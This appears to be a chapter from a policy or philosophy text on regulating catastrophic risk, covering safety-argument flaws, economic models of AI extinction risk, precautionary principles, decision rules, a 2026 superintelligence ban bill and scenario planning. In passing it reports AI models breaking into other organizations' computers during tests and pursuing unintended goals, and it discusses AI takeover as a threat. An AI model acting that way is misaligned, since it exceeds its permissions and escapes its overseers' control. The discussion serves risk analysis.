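The probability is at least as uncertain as the value of life. Posner picked a figure between the two teams' results, but those were upper bounds, which Kent stresses are not estimates. If the assumptions hold, the Moon's survival shows that the risk is no higher than a certain level, but the true risk could be far lower or zero. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, asked Harvard physicists about Posner's numbers, and they answered that the risk was effectively zero, which would make the calculation pointless. Parson doubts that such calculations will settle these decisions, because people will mostly choose between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and then adjust the numbers to fit.

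### When the safety argument may be wrong

Like Fouchier's estimate for bird flu research, the physicists' reassurance is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

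Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if so, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then:

P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With this correction, the regulator in the example would switch from release to staged release if L were between about 30 million and 30 billion. For smaller losses, she would release the technology at either probability.

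A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who know that lives depend on their arithmetic, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 the physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

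The collider's safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody would be here to consider it if the Earth had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger. But the collider had been running for five years before anyone knew that.

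The weak point in this reasoning is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flaw in an argument that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* similarly argues that specially chosen assumptions can escape the bounds set by cosmic-ray evidence, but do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Someone who thought the chance of a strangelet disaster was 1 in a billion before reading any safety report would still think so after finding a mistake in one. In the formula, replacing the second 1 in 1,000 with 1 in a billion leaves the total at 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but think that anyone using a very low value should have to argue for it.

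They applied the same test to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main worry was black holes. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that a physicist who analyzed the danger spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. At such odds, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed.

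A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the risk in the earlier example drops from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three such arguments. Several theories imply that small black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that argument also fails, the survival of dense stars suggests that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

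Worry about mistakes, if taken too far, might seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has any idea how a pencil would destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. With a collider, there is a specific story about how running it could cause a disaster, but none about how leaving it off could. Advanced AI is a harder case because there are specific stories on both sides, since it might kill everyone but might also help prevent a pandemic that would.

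### Trading economic growth against extinction

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. People should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption (10% growth divided by a 1% risk), because beyond that point the risk outweighs the growth. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person, so in this model people there should keep using it for now.

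How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which also mattered in the dismal theorem. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and the value of life rises slowly. People should then use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use AI at either level of risk aversion.

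In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth therefore justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they directly offset the chance of death. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1% is just above the 4.9% limit. A government that accepted both figures should refuse AI that only made people richer but welcome AI that also raised their life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

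Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and people discount future welfare at 3% a year. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is then about 45% with a risk aversion of 1 and about 1 in 100,000 with a risk aversion of 2.

Jones's limit of 4.9% at the same risk aversion is thousands of times higher, even though AI brings slower growth in that model. Most of the gap comes from how the models value life. Jones values a year of life at six times yearly consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start out with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life is barely worth living. When risk aversion is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and people are so close to the maximum possible welfare that growth can add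 almost nothing. Putting Jones's value of life into Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 8%.

Growiec and Prettner note that the people who decide whether to build such systems may be less risk averse than everyone else, since the leaders of AI companies have succeeded in business by taking risks. Jones points out that in these calculations, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover or have children. If they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower than those in the table.

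## Precautionary principles

Estimates of how much extinction risk a government should accept range from 1 in 100,000 to almost even odds, depending on assumptions that few ministers could defend in public. Someone who distrusts such calculations may prefer a *precautionary principle*. The term covers any principle that does not allow uncertainty about a serious threat to excuse inaction, or that calls for protective action against such a threat. Some versions would change regulators' work very little and others would stop a technology outright, so a minister's promise to follow "the" precautionary principle is indefinite unless it specifies which version.

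### The Rio, Wingspread and European texts

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration. A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe tried to define the principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The European Commission issued guidance in February 2000 because the European Union's treaty bases environmental policy on the principle without defining it.

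| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) | European Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Threats of harm to health or the environment | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
| Instruction | Do not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures | If action is needed, keep it proportionate, weigh costs and benefits, and review it as the science develops |
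| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On those who want to carry out the activity | On producers in some cases, but not as a general rule |

Under the Rio text, the regulator in the invented example could not justify releasing the technology on the grounds that nobody has proved it hazardous. She could still release it for another reason, such as a belief that monitoring would cost more than it is worth. Under the Wingspread text, she should take some precaution unless the developers persuade her that she need not. The Commission's guidance fits staged release best, since it calls for regular review and says that a total ban is not always a proportionate response. None of the texts specifies how serious a threat must be or how good the evidence for it must be.

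### Choosing, judging evidence and assigning the burden of proof

People often talk past one another about precaution because some mean a rule for choosing policies, others a standard of evidence, and others a burden of proof.

The philosopher David Resnik's version is a decision rule under which officials should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Martin Peterson proposed a stricter rule, under which a decision-maker rejects every option with any chance of an outcome below some fixed level, then chooses among the rest by other means.

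A standard of evidence specifies what officials should accept as a basis for action. Scientists usually guard more carefully against false positives than against false negatives, because a false discovery can mislead other researchers for years. Regulators may have reason to do the opposite. If the regulator in the example treats a benign technology as hazardous and releases it in stages, society loses 30 units. If she treats a hazardous one as benign and releases it to everyone, society loses 940 units more than it would have under staged release. The loss from a missed hazard is about 31 times the loss from a false alarm, so she should choose staged release whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 30/970, or 3.1%. The decision tree gave the same break-even probability, so an analyst who maximizes expected value can also accept a low standard of evidence.

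Some philosophers think officials should give more weight to evidence of harm than to equally good evidence of safety. Critics object that anyone who does this for long will end up with a distorted picture of the world. Toxicologists have a simpler solution. They take the dose that laboratory animals can tolerate and usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, so 50 milligrams becomes half a milligram. They can use this safety margin until they have better data, without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

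The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability of hazard from 1% to 20%. If the developers must show that the probability is below 3.1% before a full release, they will fail, and there will be no full release. If their opponents must show that it is above 3.1% before the regulator can restrict anything, they will also fail, and the full release will go ahead. Developers who bear the burden have to meet whatever standard the law sets. Critics sometimes assume that they would have to prove safety with certainty, which nobody can do. The burden also affects how much testing gets done, because a company that has to demonstrate safety has a reason to run tests, while one whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise may prefer not to find out whether it is hazardous.

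### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where *regret* is how far an option falls short of the best available choice in a given state of the world.

| Policy | Worst outcome | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret |
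|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | −1000 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Staged release | −60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin selects the moratorium, because its worst outcome is zero. Minimax regret selects staged release, because the regulator could regret a moratorium by as much as 100 if the technology turned out to be benign. Neither answer changes if the loss from releasing a hazardous technology is a million instead of a thousand, so the regulator doesn't need to settle which figure is right. Maximin also ignores the benefits, so it would still select the moratorium if a benign technology were worth 10,000 units.

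The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has an example in which it is hard to say which rule is the cautious one. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. People could add large amounts of iron acetate, which would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions: the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first figure in the table below as 5, but its regret table shows that it should be −5.)

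| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is −17 with the treatment and −12 without it, so leaving the lake alone is the maximin choice. The largest regret with the treatment is 5, if it harms the animals without saving the lake. The largest regret without it is 7, if the lake dies when the treatment would have saved it. Adding the iron acetate is therefore the minimax-regret choice. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. An expected-value maximizer would treat the lake if the chance that the treatment works were above 5 in 12, or about 42%.

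Steel concludes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that precaution cannot mean both maximin and minimax regret if it is to guide policy, because the two rules can recommend opposite actions. Each rule also has its own flaw. For example, if one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because it yields one unit more in the worse state, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

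Minimax regret has the odd feature that an option the rule rejects can affect the choice between the others. Suppose that staged release of a hazardous technology led to a loss of 80 units instead of 60. With all three policies available, the largest regrets are 1,000 for immediate release, 80 for staged release and 100 for the moratorium, so the rule selects staged release. If a court then forbids immediate release, the best available result for a benign technology falls from 100 to 70, and so the moratorium's largest regret also falls to 70. That is less than the 80 for staged release, so the rule now selects the moratorium.

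### Gardiner's conditions for maximin, applied to AI

Hardly anyone defends maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, defends it when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
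4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

His example is insurance, where people pay a small sum to rule out ruin. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

*Insecure probabilities.* Serious people put the chance of extinction by AI anywhere from well under 1% to about 50%, and their estimates have not converged after months of debate. The probabilities therefore seem insecure enough to meet this condition. Steel's stricter version requires that we know nothing about the probabilities. AI may not meet that version, since there is at least some reason to reject a figure of one in a million. Phillips-Robins, who regards deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking, would presumably say that no government decision meets it.

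*Little interest in further gains* is the hardest condition for AI to meet. In defending precaution against climate catastrophe, Catriona McKinnon compares an overheated planet with wasting some money that people could have spent on better things. An unnecessary moratorium on AI might also leave people to die from diseases that AI would have cured. In Jones's model, people would accept a risk of extinction above 25% in return for halving the death rate. Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold whenever some outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Many people feel that way about extinction. But every option carries some tiny risk of extinction, so someone who applied this view strictly could never choose anything.

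Gardiner's argument for maximin requires that the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. In the example, immediate release has such an outcome, but staged release does not, because its worst result is a loss of 60. The argument therefore gives the regulator no reason to prefer the moratorium to staged release unless she thinks the monitors might miss a hazard that causes the full catastrophe. The argument also assumes that the moratorium is safe. If other countries build the technology anyway, a national ban does not guarantee safety, and there may be no safe option to choose.

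*Realistic outcomes.* AI models have already broken into other organizations' computers during tests, so some loss of control is realistic. Human extinction would require many further steps, and people disagree about whether those steps are realistic or merely imaginable.

On balance, the conditions support ruling out immediate release much better than they support a moratorium. Steel objects more generally that the conditions describe an easy decision. Almost any sensible rule will recommend a cheap measure that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, but officials mostly need help when protection is expensive and might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better.

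A cautious person can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is a dislike of unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn. The other, *risk-avoidance*, is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when everyone knows the probabilities, and the article finds it the better foundation for a precautionary principle. In one simple form of risk-avoidance, the analyst starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. With a 5% chance of hazard, release is then worth:

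−1000 + 1100 × 0.95² ≈ −7

Its ordinary expected value is 45. Staged release, worked out the same way, is worth about 57. Staged release now beats release at probabilities above 1.6%, down from 3.1%, and the moratorium is best above 32.1%, down from 53.8%. This method lets a regulator be more or less cautious, but she again needs a probability.

### Risks on both sides

The most famous objection is Cass Sunstein's. He considers a strong version of the principle, which requires regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation can also create dangers. Banning a pesticide may lead to hunger, and delaying a drug may kill patients. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating, and gives no guidance.

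This objection applies well to advanced AI, because AI might also prevent a disaster. Suppose only the new technology can stop a coming pandemic, so that a moratorium would lead to a loss of 1,000 units.

| Policy | Benign | Hazardous | Averts another disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 100 | −1000 | 100 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Staged release | 70 | −60 | 70 | −60 | 60 |
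| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | 1100 |

Maximin now selects staged release instead of the moratorium, and minimax regret still selects staged release. Peterson's rule of striking out potentially catastrophic options also leaves only staged release. But if staged release were not available, his rule would strike out both remaining policies, which is the result Sunstein describes, and maximin would leave them tied. Whether precaution gives an answer can depend on whether someone has thought of a middle course. The answer can also depend on who drew up the table, since adding a column overturned maximin's case for the moratorium.

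Alan Randall, an economist who defends a version of the principle, replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. The paradox arises only if any risk at all triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, and Sunstein states neither assumption. Most actual versions apply only to severe threats, and Randall thinks the risks in real cases are usually lopsided. That may be true of asbestos, but it is less obviously true of AI, where well-informed people foresee catastrophes both from acting and from not acting.

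Defenders have also tried to avoid the contradiction by limiting which harms count. Some would apply the principle only when the evidence for a threat passes a fixed threshold. Steel answers that the evidence for a precaution's side effects may pass the same threshold, so the contradiction returns. Others say that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good. Steel points out that this works against regulation, because restricting something is an action and the government is therefore doing any harm that results.

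Steel's own solution, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to adjust the principle to the case. Officials first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as harm. They then find the weakest standard of evidence under which the principle does not also forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions meet this condition, they choose the least costly. Suppose the standard requires only that a scientist has described how a disaster could happen, and that both an AI takeover and a pandemic that only AI could stop meet it. The principle would then forbid both releasing the technology and banning it, so officials would have to raise the standard until only one of the two threats met it. This removes the contradiction, but the policy then depends on which disaster has the better evidence, and judging that is close to comparing their probabilities.

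Sunstein considers weaker versions, such as the Rio text, coherent but trivial, because nobody insists on absolute proof before acting. But officials and companies have often cited the lack of proof as a reason not to regulate, as they did with asbestos. Steel adds that even the weak principle rules out some ways of deciding, such as methods that cannot take account of a danger until somebody supplies a probability.

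Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, accepts that both precaution and the lack of it have drawbacks, and thinks the main task is deciding how much sacrifice is acceptable. Delay is one possible sacrifice, since an official can often wait and improve the information before deciding. Munthe treats acting on poor information that one could have improved as a moral drawback in itself.

### Which threats count as plausible

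Anyone can invent a disaster, so every workable version of the precautionary principle needs a way to ignore some threats. Ignoring those below a certain probability is hard in practice, since officials turn to precautionary principles because they do not have the probabilities.

Resnik proposes asking whether a threat is *plausible*, which he distinguishes from probable. There must be scientific arguments for taking the threat seriously. One can ask whether the hypothesis is coherent, explanatory, precise and simple, and whether it has precedents or good analogies. A threat can be plausible even if everyone thinks it is almost impossible.

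The test separates some cases well. The world-destroying pencil fails because nobody can describe how it would work. The collider's strangelet arguably passed because physicists could describe one, although they had strong reasons to think it would never form. An AI takeover has more precedent than the strangelet, since AI systems have already pursued goals their makers did not intend, but the scenario is imprecise because accounts of how it would unfold differ in almost every detail.

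If even a nearly impossible threat can be plausible, the plausibility test cannot determine how much the regulator should give up to prevent it. Resnik requires measures to be "reasonable", meaning effective, cost-effective, consistent from case to case and proportionate to the threat. But the regulator probably cannot judge proportion without some idea of likelihood. A physicist who thought the strangelet all but impossible would spend very little to prevent it, while one who gave it a 5% chance would close the collider. The regulator can use plausibility to rule out some threats without estimating their probability, but it helps much less in deciding what to do about the rest.

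### One deployment or a hundred

Suppose that a law forbids any activity with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that a company wants to release an AI system whose risk is 0.1%. The law allows it. The company then wants to release another, and so on up to a hundred. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred releases causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

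The law permits every release taken singly and forbids the series.

In *Time for Caution* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this problem is typical, because risks large enough to trigger a precautionary principle usually build up over time. A principle can prevent them only if it limits a whole course of action, including future choices. Thoma argues that such a principle also tempts decision-makers to put off stopping. In the example, the total risk passes 5% at the 52nd release, but that release adds only 0.1%, the same as the first. Real thresholds are vaguer than 5%, so an official can always make a case for one more release. She may also reason that the earlier releases did no harm and that their risk is now in the past, but if she restarts the count from zero each time, she will never stop.

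An expected-value maximizer has less trouble with this, as long as gains and losses add up across releases. If the benefit of each release outweighs a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the whole series is worthwhile too, and if it doesn't, she should refuse the first release. Her main danger is treating the 0.1% chance as zero.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies the argument to AI in a reply to *AI Survival Stories*. When officials consider a single system, the risk looks tiny and the benefit large, perhaps in medicine or public services, and the precautionary principle may even favor going ahead. When they consider all the decisions to develop advanced AI together, the risk looks large enough to call for caution. The principle doesn't specify which view officials should take, and no policy is supported by both.

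Some of the harm from AI may come from the combination of systems. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks ran down their cash reserves over decades, and the system could still absorb a shock until the reserves fell too low. No single bank caused the crash, and inspecting banks one at a time would have revealed little wrong. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks societies need similar ways to measure how vulnerable AI is making them. But Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole system on their own initiative, given how they have handled climate change.

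### How past warnings turned out

Supporters of precaution argue partly from history, saying that governments have acted too late far more often than too soon. The largest collection of evidence is *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume study by the European Environment Agency that covers asbestos, leaded petrol, mercury, mad cow disease and many other hazards. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the second volume, counts only five precautionary actions among the study's 34 cases, such as France's 1984 ban on a toxic boat paint. Much more often, decades passed between warning and action, including more than forty years for tobacco. In three cases regulators acted quickly, after only four to seven people had developed a very rare cancer or lost fertility, but by then the harm had begun.

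The agency blames several things, including opposition from companies, which almost always thought it profitable to carry on. It also found that little of the money for new technologies goes to studying their dangers. Over two decades, the European Union spent about €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, of which about 3% went to research on possible hazards.

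Critics of precaution point to cases they consider false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner analyzed 88 supposed false alarms for the second volume of the agency's study and accepted only four as cases where a government had regulated something harmless. Most of the others were real risks, open questions or alarms that had led to no regulation. Steel similarly found that governments had often not regulated at all in alleged cases of excess, and that where they had, the rules were mostly narrow, cheap and easy to reverse. For example, the American government had required a warning label on products containing saccharin.

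These counts do not show how often warnings come true, because the agency mostly chose hazards that people now know to be real. The list of false alarms is also incomplete, because when a cautious regulator blocks a product, nobody can record the people it would have helped. Where economists can measure such losses, they may be large. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting deaths from cold outnumbered those from the accident itself.

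Steel's explanation for the pattern of delay does not depend on the counts. When an influential group stands to gain soon, and the harm is uncertain, distant or likely to fall on others, political pressure favors waiting. These conditions all apply to AI companies. But most of the agency's cases involved substances that did their damage slowly and that regulators could eventually ban. The history is good evidence against waiting for proof, but much weaker evidence on whether to ban a technology whose benefits might be far greater than those of a product such as boat paint.

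### Precaution in current AI policy

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described its passage as unlikely. The bill combines a decision rule, a burden of proof and a standard of evidence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, would permanently ban *superintelligence*. The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Like Peterson's rule, the ban removes an option altogether, and no evidence of safety would bring it back. An earlier appeal by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the *Artificial Intelligence Data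 Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), called for a prohibition that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely, along with strong public support. That would put a heavy burden of proof on developers, but one they could in principle meet.

For other advanced AI, the bill puts the burden of proof on developers. Development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public.

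The standard of evidence has attracted the sharpest criticism. The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of six listed traits, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and notes that the sponsors have said today's models can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have, and a person who recklessly broke the law could face prison. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. The bill could outlaw some existing systems without pausing all AI, since many simpler systems lack the listed traits, but "could lead to" is a very low standard of evidence for a criminal offense.

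Two supporters quoted by Fortune give different reasons for the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Expected value alone could justify a ban to anyone who believes that. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument is based on the worst case, and someone could accept it without thinking that case likely.

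The same kind of reasoning can also count against a ban, as President Trump's position shows. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States must stay ahead of China. For someone who regards losing that race as a catastrophe, a domestic ban also has a terrible worst case, so maximin no longer favors it. To address this, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

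Developers have their own form of precaution, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator who can refuse permission. AI companies have so far mostly judged their own safety cases. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if their systems became too capable for their safeguards, but the promises let each company decide when that had happened.

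How much a safety case achieves depends on the standard it has to meet. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report works much like a safety case. METR thought the risk was probably low but did not find the report's argument convincing enough, so the report would meet a legal standard of "probably safe" but not one that required confidence. A regulator who approved such reports one model at a time would also need to track the models' combined risk, because a hundred systems can each have a convincing safety case and still carry a combined risk of 9.5%.

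## Scenario planning

Adding one column to the regulator's table overturned the maximin argument for a moratorium, so a lot depends on who chooses the columns. Scenario planners concentrate on choosing them. They write several accounts of how the future might go, called *scenarios*, and check how each policy would fare in each one. They do not offer the scenarios as predictions, and many refuse on principle to assign them probabilities.

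### From nuclear war to the 1973 oil shock

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, developed scenario planning in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so he had no record to study. Kahn wrote out how a crisis might lead to a first strike and what each side might do next, and he borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

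The oil company Shell made the method famous. Its planners in London, led by Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, thought the company relied too much on forecasts that extended past trends. Their first scenarios, in 1971, merely combined the obvious uncertainties, and Wack considered them useless for making decisions. For the next set, the planners separated what was uncertain from what was bound to happen. Demand for oil was growing fast and American wells had almost no spare capacity. Some exporting countries with small populations were earning more than they could spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground. In 1972 the planners told Shell's managers to expect the oil price to jump, perhaps around 1975, when an agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation. They said business could continue as usual only if several extremely unlikely events happened at once.

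In October 1973, war broke out in the Middle East and Arab producers cut oil supplies. By January, the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. In the popular account, Shell was ready and rose from one of the weakest large oil companies to one of the strongest.

There is good evidence that Shell's planners described the danger beforehand and for the right reasons. The claim that the scenarios helped Shell rests largely on accounts by people who worked on them. Wack himself wrote in 1985 that many managers had found the presentations interesting but had not changed what they did, though he thought Shell reacted faster than its rivals once the shock came. That may be true, but Shell's results also depended on where its oil fields and refineries were, and nobody can say how it would have done without the scenarios. Companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly have also attracted far fewer articles.

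### Four stories and three policies

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. State the decision the scenarios are supposed to inform.
2. List the forces that could affect how it turns out.
3. Choose the two that matter most and are most uncertain, and use them as the axes of a grid.
4. Write a story for each of the grid's four corners.
5. Test every option in every story.
6. Pick early signs that would show which story is coming true.

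Suppose the regulator's technology is a new kind of AI, and she chooses the speed of progress and international cooperation as her axes. If the technology is benign, each policy is worth the same as before in all four stories. The stories differ in what happens if it is hazardous.

- *Slow progress, cooperation.* Monitors find the hazard in time to stop a staged release. A moratorium holds, because other countries have agreed to one too.
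- *Slow progress, rivalry.* There is no agreement. Monitors at home still find the hazard early, and rival governments stop when they see the evidence. Under a moratorium nobody at home would be looking, so a rival would release the technology and the harm would spread.
- *Fast progress, cooperation.* The system improves so quickly that most of the damage is done before the monitors report. A moratorium still holds.
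- *Fast progress, rivalry.* The monitors are too slow, and a rival releases the technology whatever the regulator does.

| Story | Release, if hazardous | Staged release, if hazardous | Moratorium, if hazardous | Staged release is best when *p* is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow, cooperation | −1000 | −60 | 0 | 3.1% to 53.8% |
| Slow, rivalry | −1000 | −60 | −500 | above 3.1% |
| Fast, cooperation | −1000 | −600 | 0 | 7.0% to 10.4% |
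| Fast, rivalry | −1000 | −600 | −500 | 7.0% to 41.2% |

A planner would not normally calculate the last column, because it requires thinking about *p*. She would instead look for the stories in which each policy fails. Immediate release does badly in all four stories if the technology is hazardous. Staged release does badly when progress is fast, and the moratorium does badly when there is rivalry.

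She would then try to repair the policies. Staged release fails in the fast stories because people take too long to react, so she might require an automatic shutdown that does not depend on a minister's decision. If this cut the loss from 600 to 200, staged release would be best between 3.6% and 25.9% in the third story, and at anything above 3.6% in the fourth.

A policymaker might watch for early signs of which scenario is unfolding, such as how quickly each new system improves on the last and whether rival governments let inspectors in. If she also decided in advance how to respond to each sign, the exercise would become an adaptive plan.

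### Choosing which futures to include

Scenarios built on two axes are convenient but leave out a lot. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, estimates that people can reason directly about combinations of at most around four to six factors.

Some scenario exercises vary a single factor. The economist Anton Korinek considered three futures: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about five. The OECD's 2026 paper on AI trajectories to 2030 likewise presents four scenarios as plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

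Other scenario studies consider many factors, but not together. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their factors allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly examined each factor separately. Convergence Analysis points out that this can hide effects that appear only when factors combine. For example, someone might generally prefer slow progress but prefer fast progress if AI turned out to be easy to control.

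Kyle Kilian and colleagues built scenarios from 14 factors, which can combine in 15,116,544 ways. They surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. This keeps the number of scenarios manageable, but any mistakes the experts made carry over into the scenarios.

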